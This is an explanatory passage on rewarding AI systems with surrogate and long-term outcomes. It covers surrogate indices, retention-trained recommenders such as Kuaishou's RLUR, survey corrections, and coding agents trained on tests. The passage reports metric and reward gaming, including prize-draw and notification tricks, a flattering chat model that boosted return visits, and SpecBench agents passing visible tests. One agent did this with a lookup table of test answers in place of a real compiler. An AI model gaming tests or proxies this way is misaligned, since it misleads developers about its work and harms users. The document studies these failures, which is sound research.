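Recent and earlier customers with the same background and the same first month must be equally likely to stay. The old records must also include customers whose first months were similar to those of recent customers, because otherwise the formula extrapolates.

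Surrogacy and comparability are strong assumptions, and the shop can't check them with these two samples, because it never sees the assistant and the late outcome for the same customer. Surrogacy is especially doubtful for a permanent change, which, as Sigerson and colleagues point out, goes on affecting people after the early measurements stop. The new assistant will keep advising customers for another eleven months, and the first month's data can't include that advice.

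### Raising the surrogate without the outcome

Suppose half of the shop's customers are interested in its products. They visit the website within a month, and 80% of them still buy after a year. The others don't visit, and 40% of them still buy. If visiting is the only surrogate, the index is 80% for visitors and 40% for everyone else.

Now the shop tries three new assistants. The first gives better advice, which makes another 10% of customers interested. The second tells customers to log in next week to see if they have won a prize draw, which brings in another 20% of customers, none of them interested in the products. The third runs the same draw but also sends daily reminders, which annoy people and reduce the share who stay by five percentage points.

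| Assistant | Visit within a month | Predicted to stay | Actually stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Better advice | 60% | 64% | 64% |
| Prize draw | 70% | 68% | 60% |
| Prize draw with reminders | 70% | 68% | 55% |

The index ranks both prize draws above better advice, although neither draw helps. Surrogacy has failed because a visit no longer predicts as well that a customer will stay. Among customers who visit, 80% of those with the old assistant stay, but only about 69% of those offered the prize draw do.

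Athey and colleagues give a similar example with clickbait. In records of informative advertisements, people who click often buy, because both actions come from interest in the product. A clickbait advertisement produces clicks without that interest. Athey and colleagues suggest adding another surrogate, such as time spent on the website, which would probably reduce the error. In the shop, prize hunters check their result and leave, so an index based on whether visitors looked at a product would correctly predict 60% for the plain prize draw. It would also predict 60% for the version with reminders, where the true figure is 55%, because it doesn't measure annoyance at the reminders.

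The last row of the table is a case of the *surrogate paradox*, in which a surrogate predicts the wrong sign for the late effect. The assistant increases visits, and customers who visit are more likely to stay, yet it drives customers away. The paradox can therefore occur even when the surrogate and the late outcome are strongly correlated. Online platforms have seen a few such reversals, mostly after changes to the quality of what they show.

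### Comparing predictions with real late outcomes

Athey and colleagues tested their index on nine years of data from a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. They treated Riverside as the experiment and hid its late outcomes, then fitted the index on three other places, hiding who had received training there. The programme's true effect in Riverside was a rise in employment of 6.4 percentage points, averaged over the nine years.

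The index predicted an effect of 6.1 points using surrogates from the first six quarters, but only 1.1 points using one quarter, because much of the effect hadn't appeared yet. Average employment over the first six quarters was 11.7 points higher in the training group, which overstated the lasting effect because the advantage later faded. A simple running average needed more than six years to get close to the true figure. The index did better because the records from the other places showed how much early employment tends to last.

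The researchers also used the hidden data to check the assumptions. With six quarters of surrogates, they found no sign that surrogacy failed. Comparability failed a statistical test, although the difference between the places was only about one percentage point. The estimate relied heavily on the assumptions. Without assuming surrogacy, the same early data would have been compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points.

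At Netflix, two-week decisions based on a surrogate index agreed with two-month ones 95% of the time. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The late outcome was a daily measure averaged over 63 days, and the index predicted it from the same measure on each of the first 14 days.

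Always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 79% of the time, because about four in five versions had no statistically significant effect at two months. The 95% is less impressive given that baseline, and also because the 63-day average includes the 14 days used to predict it.

The results for launches are more informative. The paper's abstract seems to describe both 79% and 65% as recall, but in the main text 79% is precision and 65% is recall. If Netflix would launch 100 versions based on the two-month results, using the index would select 65 of them (the recall) and about 17 others, so 79% of the selected versions would also be launched based on the two-month results (the precision). None of the wrongly selected versions had a significantly harmful effect at two months. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the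 missed launches, while shorter tests could leave room for up to four times as many. This assumes that the additional ideas tested would be as good as the current ones.

Netflix used the index to judge changes that people had designed. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used such an index to learn a policy for choosing which digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe* should get a discount, from $6.93 a week to $4.99 for eight weeks. In an experiment with about 45,000 subscribers, 806 received the discount. The surrogates, measured over the next six months, were each subscriber's payments and the number of articles they read in each section of the website.

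After 18 months, the researchers could compare policies learned from three kinds of data:

| Policy learned from | Result, measured by 18-month revenue |
|---|---|
| Surrogate index, using 2 to 6 months of data | Better than giving nobody a discount |
| Revenue over the first 1 to 6 months | Not detectably better than giving nobody a discount |
| Actual 18-month revenue | About $8 per subscriber better than the six-month index, but the difference could be zero |

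The index failed when it used only one month of data, probably because the discount lasted eight weeks and nobody had yet returned to full price. Early revenue is also a poor guide to discounts, because a discount lowers revenue immediately, while the benefit comes later from subscribers who would otherwise have cancelled.

The comparison with 18-month revenue is encouraging but imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of $24 per subscriber with the index to a gain of $5, and Sigerson and colleagues note that the test had low statistical power. The two policies also made the same choice for 72% of subscribers, so the result depends on the remaining 28%. The study's best-known figure, a gain of $4–5 million over three years from two experiments, is projected from the index. If the index overrates some kind of subscriber, the policy will favour those subscribers and the projection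 will overstate the policy's gain.

Yang and colleagues also show that learning a policy requires less of an index than measuring an effect does. It is enough that

sign(τ̃(x)) = sign(τ(x))

for every pair of actions and every type of subscriber x, where τ̃ is the difference between the actions that the index predicts and τ is the real one. An index that predicts a gain of $20 when the real gain is $5 still leads to the right decision. One that predicts $20 when the discount really loses $5 does not, and the company loses $5 on each such subscriber.

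### Updating the prediction as results arrive

An ordinary surrogate index uses measurements up to a fixed date, whereas Spotify's *Impatient Bandits* system (Zhang and colleagues) keeps revising its forecast. The late outcome is the number of days on which someone listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it.

The system first uses old shows with complete 60-day results to estimate how much people typically listen on each day, how much shows differ, and how listening on one day relates to listening on another. These estimates provide a starting prediction for any new show, which consists of a bell curve for each day's average listening and the correlations between the days.

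Each day, the system updates its estimate for every show with the data that has arrived. Someone who discovered a show ten days ago contributes ten days of data. Because the days are correlated, those ten also change the forecast for the remaining fifty days. This procedure is a *Bayesian filter*.

Suppose that shows' early listening has a correlation of 0.8 with their 60-day totals, and that enough people have tried a new show to average out individual differences. If its early listening is one standard deviation above normal, the filter predicts a total 0.8 standard deviations above normal. The uncertainty in the forecast shrinks from 1 standard deviation to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. More early listeners can't reduce it further, because early listening is an imperfect predictor of the total, but data from later days can. A plain surrogate index leaves out this remaining uncertainty, so with enough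 data its forecast has a calculated uncertainty of practically zero.

The system then uses the uncertainty to choose recommendations through *Thompson sampling*. For each user, it draws one random value from its probability distribution for each show's expected total and recommends the show with the highest draw. Suppose show A has an expected total of 10 days with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the newer show B has 9 days with a standard deviation of 2. B will have the higher draw about 31% of the time. B therefore gets enough listeners for the system to estimate its total more precisely, and if its results are poor, the system recommends it less often.

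Zhang and colleagues measure how much the partial results help with a quantity they call the *value of progressive feedback*. It is the amount of information that incomplete results give about a show's true average outcome, beyond what complete results already give. Their upper limit on the average regret per recommendation is

e^(−VoPF) × (limit when using only complete results),

plus a small rounding error. VoPF is the value of progressive feedback. In the example, before any complete results exist, VoPF = ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51, so the limit falls to 60% of what it would be if the system waited. If early listening revealed nothing, VoPF would be 0 and the system would do no better than waiting.

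In simulations with data from 200 real shows, Spotify's method did only slightly worse than a system that could see all 60 days of results immediately. A system trained on whether people returned the day after discovering a show kept making serious mistakes. When new shows kept replacing old ones, waiting for complete results was about as bad as using the next-day signal, and Spotify's method had less than half the regret of either. That advantage depended on what the method had learned from old shows. With an uninformative starting belief, it did about as badly as waiting.

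Spotify also ran a two-month live test involving hundreds of millions of users, on a row of podcasts that the user hadn't heard before. Both versions ranked each show by

P(user tries the show | user sees it) × E[days of listening | user tries it].

The existing version estimated the second term from complete 60-day results and gave new shows a standard value, while the new version used the filter. Recently released shows appeared about as often in both, but the new version chose different ones. With the new version, users were nearly 30% more likely to try a recent show when it appeared, and the resulting days and minutes of listening over 60 days rose by more than 50% per appearance. Across all shows, days of listening per appearance rose by 7% and minutes by over 10%, while users tried slightly fewer new shows.

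These figures measure actual listening over 60 days, so they don't depend on the filter's own forecasts. But the live test ranked shows by their average forecast and didn't deliberately explore, so it supports the filter but didn't test Thompson sampling. It also measured success by continued listening, which may not be what users would want on reflection.

### Training on the prediction

Spotify's system chooses among podcasts that other people made, and the *Globe*'s policy could only give a discount or withhold it. A chat assistant writes its own messages, so it can take actions that the old records don't cover. If the shop uses the index as the reward, training will push the assistant toward anything that raises the prediction.

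Suppose one possible change in a hundred works like the prize draw. A team that tests ten changes has about a 10% chance of including one. A training process that tries thousands will almost certainly find one, and will select it over better advice because the index gives it 68% instead of 64%. The index can therefore fail quickly as a reward, even if it would have worked well for the team for years.

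A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave an example of "metric gaming" on online platforms. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that increased activity seven days after users joined also increased it at 60 days. A team then looks for ways to increase activity at seven days, and finds that it can send users a notification every seven days. People open the app because of the notification, and an increase at seven days no longer predicts an increase at 60 days.

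Suppose 60% of users who are active on day 7 are also active on day 60, compared with 20% of the others. If a notification makes another 10% of users open the app on day 7, the index predicts that activity on day 60 will be 4 percentage points higher. If the notification has no lasting effect, the actual increase is zero. No notification goes out on day 60, as the nearest ones are on days 56 and 63. If the company had measured the late outcome on day 63 instead, the notifications would have raised both the index and the late outcome.

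Training can also push the surrogates outside the range of the old data. Suppose the shop's formula is a 40% chance of staying plus 5 percentage points per visit, fitted to customers who made between zero and eight visits in their first month. An assistant that got customers to log in on all 30 days would have a predicted rate of 190%. Capping the prediction at 100% would still give the assistant a perfect score.

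This kind of gaming is in one respect worse than gaming a star rating. An index's estimates are in the units of the late outcome, so gaming looks like an improvement in the thing the company wants, whereas a designer who sees star ratings rise knows that they are only ratings. The confidence intervals don't help much. Sigerson and colleagues warn that they are often narrower for index estimates than for direct measurements of the late outcome, and that they leave out the chance that the index's assumptions are wrong.

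### Surrogates with a hidden cause

The prize draw and the notifications work for the same reason. Interested customers visit more and stay longer, so visits predict staying even if visiting does nothing to keep a customer. Interest is a hidden common cause of visiting and staying, and an assistant can produce visits without it. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) shows that such a cause can break both surrogacy and comparability, even when the assistant affects the late outcome only through the surrogates.

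Hidden causes are common on online platforms. For instance, people with more free time use a service more both now and later. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which methods based on observational records often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes got its sign wrong. But participants from two organisations reported that indices fitted to such records usually led to the same launch decisions as the real late outcomes.

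Hung and Chen correct for the hidden cause with two indirect measures of it. The first must be available in both samples, and neither the assistant nor the surrogates may affect it. The shop could use how often a customer opened its emails before the chat. The second is needed only in the old records, and it must not improve the prediction of whether a customer stays once we know the customer's interest, background and surrogates. A survey answer about how much the customer enjoys reading about televisions might qualify. Adjusting for one noisy measure of interest would remove only part of the influence of interest, but a second measure lets us work out how much of the first is noise.

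The corrected index would count visits only to the extent that they help keep customers, so the shop's prize draw would get no credit. When applied to Job Corps, a US job-training programme, the method gave estimates close to the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased. Measures that meet the conditions are hard to find, because the shop can't see customers' interest directly and so can't easily check whether the conditions hold.

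The correction also can't detect an effect that bypasses the surrogates, such as annoyance at the reminders. Hung and Chen have to assume that no such effect exists, because neither sample contains both the treatment and the late outcome. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026) calculate a range of possible late effects when surrogacy may fail. A range is useful to a person deciding whether to launch something, but to use it in training, designers would have to choose one number from it. The low end would be a cautious choice.

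### Refitting the index

The more general fix is to keep running long experiments and refit the index with the results. The shop would give some randomly chosen customers the new assistant and others an older one, wait a year, and compare the actual difference in how long customers stayed with the difference the index predicted. If customers who visited for the prize draw stayed no longer than non-visitors, the shop would give less weight to visits in the index or add a measure that separates prize-draw visitors from other visitors.

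Spotify's filter already makes part of this repair. If a show attracts a lot of early listening and then loses its audience, the filter uses data from the later days to lower its forecast for that show within 60 days. It would still forecast too high at first for the next such show, until someone refitted the correlations it had learned from old shows.

Sigerson and colleagues' participants preferred to learn indices from experiments where possible, but many platforms have too few long experiments. Fitting an index from experiments alone takes at least one long experiment per component, so an index with ten surrogates needs at least ten. The experiments also have to test the kind of change the index will be used to judge, because an index learned from changes to notifications can be very misleading about changes to ranking. And companies tend to stop experiments early when the effects are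 very large, good or bad, so the long experiments include few of the extreme changes that training might find.

Even in a good collection of experiments, chance can create a false link between the early and late measures. If one group happens to get users who are slightly more active, it will look better on both measures, even when the change being tested does nothing. An index fitted across many such experiments would include that false link. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and measure the early effect on one half and the late effect on the other, so that the same chance imbalance can't affect both.

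Long experiments also require engineers to maintain two versions of the product, and some users get the worse one for the whole period. The workshop's participants thought that at least a few were worth running anyway, because a company can't otherwise find out whether its index works.

For a system in training, the larger problem is the time between corrections. An index for a 60-day outcome can be refitted with new results about six times a year if experiments run one after another, and one for a yearly outcome only once. With a yearly outcome, a shop that updates its assistant every day would make 365 updates before the first correction, all rewarded by a formula fitted to the behaviour of earlier assistants. Starting a new experiment every month would bring monthly corrections after the first year, but each would be based on the assistant as it was a year earlier. The shop can limit the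 damage by changing the assistant less between corrections, but this gives up some of the speed that made the index attractive.

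## Recommender systems trained to bring users back

The operator of a video app can often see by the next day whether a user has come back, whereas a television shop may wait a year to find out whether it has kept a customer. The operator can therefore train its recommender directly on return visits, without an index that predicts them. Several apps now do this, though with delays of hours or days rather than months.

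### From clicks to return visits

A recommender that maximises clicks favours misleading titles, because viewers click before they have seen the video. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop with experts from seven large platforms.

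Most large platforms still rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as the chance that a user will click, comment or keep watching. According to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), they do so because it raises retention. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Early signals and retention therefore largely agree, and the harder problem is how to weight the early signals.

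A post's score is typically a weighted sum of predictions, one for each kind of engagement. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop thought active engagement, such as writing a long comment or following a creator, deserved more weight if the goal was retention. But they had no agreed method for finding the best weights. Experiments can test only a few combinations, and in records of past behaviour it is hard to separate the effect of a post from the habits of the people who saw it.

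### How Kuaishou trains on the time until a user returns

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, uses reinforcement learning to choose these weights. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe its system, RLUR, in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*. A session begins when a user opens the app and ends when they leave. During the session, the app repeatedly requests videos and gets six at a time.

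At each request, existing models predict eight responses to every candidate video, including watch time, likes, follows and comments. RLUR's action is a list of eight weights between 0 and 4. The score of a video with predictions x₁ to x₈ is

f(a, x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₈x₈,

and the user gets the six videos with the highest scores. Choosing eight numbers is much easier to learn than choosing among millions of videos. It also limits gaming, since RLUR can't write a misleading title or send a notification. It can still favour whatever mix of existing videos brings people back, for good or bad reasons.

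The late signal is the *returning time*, T(sᵢ), which runs from the last request of session i to the first request of the next session. Every request except the last gets a return-time reward of zero. RLUR tries to minimise

T(s₁) + γT(s₂) + γ²T(s₃) + …,

with γ = 0.95. A critic learns to predict this total from each request, which spreads credit over the session. RLUR discounts only between sessions. If it also discounted between requests, the first request in a session of 50 would give the returning time only about 8% of its full weight.

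One of three difficulties Cai and colleagues faced is that returning times depend heavily on events outside the app. RLUR therefore divides the actual returning time by a prediction for that user and caps the ratio at 3. To make the prediction, it estimates the probability P that the user will return within T_β, the time within which 60% of returns happen. The predicted time is (1 − P) × T_β.

Suppose the threshold is 20 hours. The predicted return time is then 5 hours for a frequent user with P = 0.75 and 15 hours for an occasional user with P = 0.25. If both return after 10 hours, the frequent user's ratio is 2, which counts against the recommendations, while the occasional user's is 0.67, which counts in their favour. The prediction is a lower bound on the expected time, so it corrects only roughly for users' habits.

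Frequent users also generate most of the data and return quickly whatever the app shows them. To stop them from dominating training, RLUR trains one policy for very active users and another for less active ones.

The remaining difficulty is that the policy has changed by the time the user returns, so the data is stale. Cai and colleagues found that a standard remedy, training the policy to stay close to the old one, either failed to stabilise training or made learning too slow. They instead multiply the policy's loss by a factor that depends on how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to choose the recorded action. They describe this as giving less weight to samples where the policy has shifted a lot. But the factor is never below 1, so it looks more like a penalty for moving away from the old policy.

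### The helper reward and the results

RLUR doesn't rely on returning time alone. It also rewards watch time and interactions such as likes and comments at every request, and adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar user histories. A separate critic, Q_I, predicts these rewards, and the policy minimises

λ_T Q_T − λ_I Q_I,

where Q_T is the predicted returning time and both weights are 1. The immediate rewards give the policy something to learn from before users return, and they correlate with returning.

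Unlike potential-based shaping, this helper reward can change which policy is best. RLUR may learn to recommend a mix of videos that adds watch time but makes users take longer to return. The helper reward may even outweigh the returning-time term, because watch time counts in seconds. A minute of viewing adds 60 points, while the capped ratio for returning time is at most 3. Cai and colleagues don't mention rescaling either quantity. If they rescaled neither, RLUR was still training mostly on an early signal.

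They first tested RLUR on simulated users built from Kuaishou's records. The baseline was the cross-entropy method, a trial-and-error search for good weights.

| Method | Average days until return | Share returning the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 2.036 | 0.587 |
| Return-time reward only, counting the next return | 2.001 | 0.596 |
| Return-time reward only, counting later returns too | 1.961 | 0.601 |
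| Full RLUR | 1.892 | 0.618 |

Counting later returns helped, and the corrections and helper rewards together helped more. In the live app, Cai and colleagues randomly assigned users to RLUR or the cross-entropy method. RLUR's gains grew slowly for 80 days and then rose sharply until day 100, a jump the paper doesn't explain. After that, RLUR's users opened the app 0.450% more often, and the number of daily active users was 0.2% higher. Next-day retention was higher by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%.

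These gains are small but valuable for an app of this size, and Cai and colleagues count a 0.01% improvement in retention as statistically significant. The simulated gain in next-day retention was about 5%, roughly a hundred times the live gain, so simulated results for such systems deserve little trust. The live test also compared only the complete system with the old search method, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from training on returning time.

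### Shorter horizons and learned rewards

Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, avoid learning across a whole month of visits. They split the monthly total into

reward per recommendation × recommendations per session × sessions per month.

Suppose an online shop can recommend exactly what a customer came for, which produces one purchase per session and three sessions a month. It could instead mix in products that show its wider range, which produces 0.8 purchases per session but five sessions a month. The mixture produces four purchases a month rather than three, but a system that treats each session separately will recommend only what the customer came for, because that produces more purchases per session.

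Mazoure and colleagues' method learns within short sessions but adds a bonus at the end of each one, equal to the estimated value of the customer's future visits. In four test settings, it outperformed systems trained on clicks or single sessions. However, the bonus acts as a surrogate index. The method first estimates it from customers of the old system, so the estimate can be wrong for customers whom a new policy treats very differently.

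Other systems specify the reward differently. In *PrefRec* (Xue, Cai and colleagues, 2022), a person or program compares pairs of user histories and prefers the one in which the user becomes more active. A model then learns to assign a reward to each step so that the preferred histories tend to have higher totals. This avoids writing a reward by hand, but greater activity remains the goal. *Sequential Recommendation for Optimizing Both Immediate Feedback and Long-term Retention* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains on both click-through rate and return frequency, with weights that depend on the user.

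More recent systems have also gone back to using early signals, choosing ones that predict whether users will return. Pinterest's system in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) ranks items higher if a user will probably save them and come back to them. Meta has built a system around a survey question about whether users intend to return.

### How often early and late results disagree

Training on later results matters most when they would reverse the conclusion drawn from early ones. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought such reversals were rare. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it couldn't find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The participants also thought that published examples make reversals look more common than they are, because a reversal makes a more interesting paper.

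The workshop identified three kinds of change for which reversals are more common. The first is a change to the quality or relevance of content. When Microsoft's search engine, Bing, deliberately gave some users worse results, they searched more to complete the same task but gradually came back less often. The second is aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave. The third is some price changes, such as Airbnb's, which a short test can misjudge because some people book further ahead than others.

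The best-known long experiments include reversals as well as effects that only grew or shrank:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Higher than for other users after a year |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Recovered and rose above the comparison group after three months |
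| Pinterest added badges that draw users back | Daily users up 7% | Still up, by 2.5% |

When Facebook removed quality signals from its ranking, activity rose at first but fell in the long run. The biggest effect came from dropping the penalties for clickbait and for pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. In the notification experiment, Facebook's data scientists kept the test running because they suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes their account of usage gradually recovering over the year. A system trained on only the first few weeks of these experiments would have learned to send more notifications and show more clickbait.

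Even when an effect keeps its sign over time, its size can change enough to alter a decision. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the number of advertisements for almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an internet radio service, over 21 months. Listeners in the nine groups heard between about 2.7 and 5.0 advertisements an hour. Each extra hourly advertisement reduced listening by about 2.1% in the final month, roughly three times the estimate after one month. If Pandora were willing to lose up to 1% of its listening for the revenue from an extra hourly advertisement, it would add the advertisement based on a one-month test but not based on the full experiment.

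The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. About 82% of the lost listening came from people using Pandora on fewer days or leaving, and the other 18% came from people listening for less time on the days they used it. Measuring only listening time per visit would therefore have missed most of the harm. In a later study of more than seven million users, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found that the effect on listening again took more than a year to level off, while the effect on paid subscriptions levelled off in less than six months.

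Showing more advertisements in Google search changes clicks immediately, but users may also slowly learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, separated the two effects by showing the treatment and control groups the same advertisements after the test ended. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what users had learned. To track this learning during the test, they also gave the treatment to a new random group each day and compared that group with the one that had received it from the start.

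These studies usually lasted about three months. Users on smartphones reacted so strongly that Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, whereas a short test would have supported showing more ads. Google reports that the cut benefited both users and the business.

The evidence that reversals are rare is weaker than it looks, because most industry tests last two weeks or less, too short to catch a reversal that takes a year. Sigerson and colleagues also say that systematic evidence is scarce. Reversals may well be rare among ordinary product changes, but a system like RLUR changes the mix of content, and workshop participants expected more reversals from changes of that kind.

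RLUR's horizon is too short for it to learn from most of these cases. With γ = 0.95, the weights on all future returning times add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the horizon is roughly 20 sessions. That is about three weeks for someone who opens the app once a day and four days for someone who opens it five times a day. Ranking changes take around a month to reach half their eventual effect on daily use. The gains in Kuaishou's live test were still there after 100 days, which is somewhat reassuring, but the policy didn't train on that result.

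### Returning without being better off

A user who watches Kuaishou for 40 minutes every evening has a returning time, as RLUR measures it, of 23 hours and 20 minutes. If the app got the user to stop halfway and return an hour later, the two gaps would average 11 hours and 40 minutes. The retention reward would improve greatly, although the user watched the same amount and gained nothing. The reward can therefore improve because users are restless as well as because they are satisfied.

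Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give a more general reason to doubt that behaviour shows what people want. They compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest emptied it, although the guest wanted to stop. Their model divides a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones.

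After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q and otherwise gets no more value from the visit. With probability p, however, the item appeals to system 1, which moves on to the next item automatically. System 2 can leave only when system 1 isn't in control. If each useful item is worth v and the time it takes is worth W, the expected number of items in a visit is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

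and the visit's net benefit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

The last term is time spent on items after the user wanted to stop. With q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1, a feed with p = 0.5 leads to visits of 11 items and a net benefit of 4. If the platform makes the feed more tempting and raises p to 0.8, visits grow to 14 items but the benefit falls to 1. At p = 0.85, the benefit is negative. System 2 decides whether to visit, so a user who expects a negative benefit quits, even though engagement had risen until then.

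In this model, retention is a better signal than watch time, because people return only if visits do them some good. But retention shows only whether the benefit is positive. The user returns at both p = 0.5 and p = 0.8, so retention alone doesn't distinguish the better feed (p = 0.5) from the worse one (p = 0.8). Watch time is higher at p = 0.8, so a system that adds it as a helper reward, as RLUR does, would choose the worse feed.

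The model also makes retention look like a better measure than it is, because it assumes that the reflective self decides when to visit. In practice, people open apps out of habit or because their phone prompts them. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) calls notifications one of the most powerful tools for bringing people back. Pinterest's badges still had an effect in the long run, so waiting doesn't always reveal when a reminder increases visits without benefiting users. Some people also stay on a social network because their friends are there, even if they don't enjoy it much.

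Returning to a service every day may not be a reliable sign that people benefit from it. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments by Tromholt and by Allcott and colleagues in which people induced to stop using social media didn't appear less happy, and some appeared happier. Chat assistants raise the same concern, since the flattering version of GPT-4o also brought more users back each day.

### Correcting retention with surveys

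Platforms can ask people what they value. Five of the seven platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already used surveys about individual posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" Only a small share of users see a survey, so the platform trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer and adds the prediction to its ranking formula. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a system, based on surveys about how well a video matches the viewer's interests.

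These predictions can improve what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another test, Facebook used a model to predict which posts users would dislike. "Worth your time" answers rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%.

But the predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If it picked posts with predicted answers two standard deviations above average, the actual answers would be only about 0.4 standard deviations above average. Survey wording also matters a great deal. The workshop found no clear public evidence that using surveys in ranking improves retention, although several platforms said some of their survey predictions correlated with retention.

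In Meta's *Retentive Relevance* survey, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answer to a model of next-day retention raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. In a 14-day live test, ranking by predicted answers increased sessions per user by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026, and reduced "not interested" responses by 2.6%.

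This survey improves the prediction of retention, though, without correcting retention as a goal. Bakhshi and colleagues also asked users whether a video was worth their time and whether it matched their interests, but neither question significantly improved the prediction. One answer about one video may be too noisy to help, or whether people return may depend little on whether they think their time was well spent. In the second case, a platform that kept only the questions that predict retention would discard the ones most likely to reveal retention's flaws as a goal.

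Surveys about a whole session come closer to hindsight feedback. Some platforms ask users about their last session at the start of the next one, when they have had time to reflect. However, these surveys miss users who regretted the session enough to quit.

Broader questions about satisfaction or well-being are even harder to use, because changes to ranking usually move the answers by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By Chou's sample-size formula, a test needs about 4,900 answers in each group to detect an effect of 0.05, and about 124,000 to detect one of 0.01. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change meant to promote "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. Ranking could still be harmful, since publishers may change what they produce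 for everyone, including the comparison group. But a company can't train a ranking policy on well-being if even changing the system's overall goal has no measurable effect on it.

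## AI agents rewarded for finished work

Changing a recommender has little effect on people's well-being, but changing a program can break the program, and developers can often trace the fault to a particular change. They can also judge the same change at several times. Suppose the television shop asks a coding agent to add a box for discount codes to its checkout page. The agent can run automated tests within minutes. Within an hour or so, the developer who asked for the box will have kept the code, rewritten it or deleted it. A *maintainer*, someone responsible for the whole program, then decides whether to merge the change into the shared version. Over the following months, the code either works or causes faults until somebody removes it.

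| Signal | Usual wait | How an agent could raise it without good work |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | Minutes | Memorise the tests, or build only what they check |
| User keeps the edit | About an hour | Attempt only easy edits |
| Maintainer merges the change | Minutes to days | Write code that looks right to a hurried reviewer |
| Code survives without faults | Months | Write code that nobody uses, or that hides its errors |

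### What tests miss

Tests are fast and inexpensive to run, so developers often use them as the reward when they train coding agents. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far agents can satisfy tests without building what the user asked for. Its 30 tasks range from a small program that reads data files (about 1,500 lines) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). The agent gets a written specification and visible tests, which it can run any number of times. The researchers then run hidden tests on the agent's code.

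The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden ones combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables and that it can group rows, while a hidden test asks for both in one query. The specification requires such combinations, so a program that follows it should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

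Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the agents often did worse on the hidden tests. Anthropic's Claude Code had a pass rate that averaged roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests across the three procedures the researchers used to refine its programs. Large gaps between the visible and hidden pass rates were more common in larger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

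The most blatant case was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up the answers in that table, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the lookup table because it scored higher, and training on the visible tests would have reinforced it for the same reason.

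Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but the agent may just have failed at a hard task. Their follow-up experiment suggests that both happen. When they added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden test results on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work when the visible tests covered it. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed.

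OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests can also reject a correct solution that takes a different approach, because developers often write them to check one particular change. An agent trained on such tests would learn to imitate the original developer's choices.

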